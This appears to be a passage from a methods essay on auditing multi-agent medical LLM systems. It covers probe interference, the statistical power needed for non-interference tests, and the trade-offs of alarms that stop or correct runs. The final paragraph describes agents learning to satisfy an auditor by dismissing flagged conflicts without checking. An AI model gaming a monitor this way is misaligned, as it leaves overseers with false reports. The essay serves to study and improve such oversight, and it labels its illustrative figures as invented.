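Two observations by Moore and colleagues bear directly on the probe effect. Beliefs shifted most reliably when the moderator or a prompt pointed out a contradiction, and the 2025 version of MedAgentAudit pointed out contradictions with the lists it inserted. Early notes in the shared record also strongly influenced later specialists, even after contrary evidence had arrived, and hiding those notes weakened the influence. An auditor's verdict in the same record could plausibly have a similar effect. Both observations come from one invented case and one model, and Moore and colleagues report no rates for either, so they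 are grounds for caution but can't be used to estimate the size of the disturbance.

### Whether the agent would act on its answer

The answers depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. They tried three versions on the paediatrician in the same scenario, asking for its stance on an infectious cause, a list of likely diagnoses, or both.

| Visit | Stance only | Leading diagnosis from the list | Stance, when asked for both |
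|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptical | Viral pharyngitis | Sceptical |
| 2 | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 3 | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 10 | Sceptical | PANDAS | Sceptical |
| 15 | Neutral | PANDAS | Believes |

At visit 2, the paediatrician is sceptical of an infectious cause when asked for its stance, but lists PANS as the leading diagnosis when asked for diagnoses. Moore and colleagues call the second kind of answer "Sherlock mode". They argue that the word "diagnoses" frees the model from its cautious role and reveals a conclusion it had already reached. That is possible, but the prompts in their appendix differ by more than one word. The stance prompt offers four fixed answers and requests reasoning "as if writing to a trusted colleague", and the list prompt does neither. The list prompt may also have created the answer rather than revealed it, because a model that has to name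 ten diagnoses will go through conditions it had no reason to consider during the visit.

Huang and colleagues got more stable answers when they reworded their question, but they had asked for a fact. The role and the wording can influence the reply much more when the question is about a doctor's stance on a disputed disease.

Moore and colleagues write that the paediatrician in Sherlock mode named an infectious cause early and acted accordingly, but they don't report measuring its actions. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their method. If the questions don't affect the dialogue, changing the question can't change what the paediatrician does during the visits, so its conduct can't match scepticism under one question and belief under another. Either at most one of the answers describes the belief behind its actions, or the questions did affect the dialogue.

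The simulation could settle this, because the laboratory orders are a record of action. A researcher would pause many runs at the same visit, put both questions to separate copies of the paediatrician, and let the original continue. The better question is the one whose answer predicts the next order. Here are invented results for 100 runs, in 35 of which the paediatrician went on to order a streptococcus test:

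| Question to the copy | Answer | Runs | Test ordered next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Believes in an infectious cause | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| Stance | Sceptical | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| List | Infectious cause first | 90 | 32 (36%) |
| List | Another cause first | 10 | 3 (30%) |

In this example, the stance helps the researcher predict what the agent will do, and the list is almost useless for that, even if it is closer to the correct diagnosis. A real test might show the opposite. Until someone runs one, an answer given at a pause is evidence of how the model responds to that question in that context, and only weak evidence of what it would do next.

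### A test of non-interference

To check a whole audit for interference, the tester extends the comparison described for the clamp case by running every question both with and without probes. Both sets of runs use the same models and settings. The tester mixes them in random order over the same days, so that changes in the provider's service affect both equally, and saves the traces from both.

When the agents have finished, one auditor judges all the traces without knowing which side they came from. Runs without live probes would otherwise have no failure counts to compare. The tester then compares three things:

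- **Answers:** how often each side is right, and how often it chooses each option on a given question.
- **Rounds:** how many cases go to a second or third round, and how often calls time out.
- **Message content:** how often agents invent findings, change their answers or leave conflicts unaddressed, and how long their messages are.

Accuracy alone is an expensive way to find a disturbance. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and the tester wants to detect a change of two percentage points. With a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (the test's power), the number of runs needed on each side is

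n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,300.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a change of one point instead of two would take four times as many runs. If accuracy were 80%, repeating all 14,400 MedAgentAudit runs without probes could detect an overall change of about 1.3 points. Each combination of system, model and question set has only 100 runs, so at that level the test could reliably detect only changes of about 16 points or more. The test could easily miss a probe that disturbed only one of the six systems.

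Using the same questions on both sides reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the system always gets 60 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its accuracy is still 80%, but the 60 easy questions add no random variation. The average of p × (1 − p) across the questions, where p is the chance of a right answer, is 0.10, compared with 0.16 if every question had an 80% chance. An analysis that compares each question with itself then needs about 3,900 runs per side instead of 6,300.

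The other two comparisons often need even fewer runs. If probes raised the share of cases that went to a second round from 10% to 20%, about 200 runs with probes and 200 without would be enough to detect the increase. These comparisons can also reveal changes that cancel out in the accuracy score.

A small experiment will usually find no significant difference even when one exists, so such a result doesn't show that the probes have no effect. The tester should decide in advance how large a difference would be tolerable, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With 6,300 runs with probes, 6,300 without, and an observed difference of 0.3 points, the 95% interval runs from about −1.1 to 1.7 points, which is inside a limit of two points either way. To have an 80% chance of passing the standard form of this test when the probes have no effect, the tester needs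 about 6,900 runs of each kind.

It also helps to include runs with a probe known to interfere, such as one that inserts lists of conflicts, as the 2025 audit did. If the test can't detect that probe's effect, finding no effect from the read-only probe is weak evidence that it doesn't interfere.

A quicker check should come first. Moore and colleagues' software reuses a saved reply only if the prompt, model version, temperature setting and message order all match. A tester could save a run without probes and replay it with them. If an agent's request is missing from the saved set, something has changed its input. This check would catch a leaked verdict within a few runs, but it can't detect a problem with delays because saved replies arrive immediately.

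Neither version of MedAgentAudit reports a test of whether the probes change the agents' behavior. Zhu and colleagues compare the six systems with single models, which shows how collaboration affects accuracy, and compare the auditor's verdicts with those of clinicians, which shows how often the auditor is right. Neither comparison includes a run without probes. The design of the 2026 audit still gives fairly strong reason to think the probes don't interfere, because an auditor that only reads has few ways to affect the agents. The 2025 version put text into the agents' prompts, so a control run was much more important there. The researchers have published their logs, so another team could add the runs without probes, though it would be safer to repeat the runs with probes too because commercial models change.

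### When an alarm may stop or correct a run

If an auditor detects the invented clamp but doesn't intervene, the measurement is undisturbed but the patient may be harmed. In a real clinic, most people would want it to raise an alarm. The 2025 version of MedAgentAudit mentions, as future work, "circuit breakers" that would halt a discussion that was going wrong. In the 2026 version, Zhu and colleagues advise rechecking the source or rerunning the workflow with corrected facts once a false finding has entered, instead of letting the agents discuss it further. This advice is sensible because agents readily repeat one another, but the researchers did not test it.

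Some failures are too common to justify an alarm. The auditor found repetition of initial views in 98.42% of cases, so an alarm for repetition would stop nearly every run. An alarm for factual hallucinations would have stopped 2,071 of the 12,451 cases in which the auditor checked for them, or about one in six. When clinicians checked 20 of the auditor's hallucination flags, they agreed with 13. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, but many of the stops would evidently be mistaken.

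A mistaken stop costs a clinician some time. A mistaken correction can do more damage, because it tells the agents to abandon a true finding. Let q be the share of flags that are right, g the chance that correcting a real error rescues the answer, and h the chance that "correcting" a sound text spoils it. Corrections raise accuracy if

q × g > (1 − q) × h.

With q at 0.65, and invented values of 20% for g and 10% for h, 100 corrections would rescue 13 answers and spoil 3.5. If g were 5% and h were still 10%, they would rescue 3.25 and spoil 3.5, so the system would do slightly better without them. Telling which case applies requires measuring g and h, but a read-only audit measures only q.

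Activating the alarm also makes it harder to measure how the system fails. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 runs contain an invented finding, and that 90 of those end in a wrong answer, as do 85 of the other 850. The overall error rate is 17.5%. If the alarm stops all 150 runs, the error rate among the finished runs is 10%. The system seems much better, although it hasn't answered any more questions correctly and 150 patients have no answer yet. A report on such a system has to include how many runs were stopped and what happened to them.

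Corrections hide more from the auditor than stops do. After a correction, the auditor can no longer observe whether the other agents would have caught the error themselves, or whether the flag was a false alarm. During testing, auditors can address this by acting on a random half of the flags and only recording the rest. The difference in outcomes between the halves measures the effect of acting on flags, and the recorded half shows how the system behaves without intervention.

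Withholding a correction to collect data would be hard to justify with real patients, but the software can split the run at the flagged step. The clinician receives the result of the corrected branch, while a copy continues in the background without the correction and provides the data. This roughly doubles the number of model calls from that step onwards, and the copy, like any rerun, must use simulated tools.

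Even when runs are split, developers will adjust a system over time until its alarms go off less often, and agents may then learn to write messages that satisfy the auditor. For example, an agent with a list of conflicts in its prompt could acknowledge and dismiss each one in a sentence without looking at the photograph, which would lower the count of unaddressed conflicts. A second auditor could check for this by asking different questions and keeping its verdicts from both the agents and the people tuning them.
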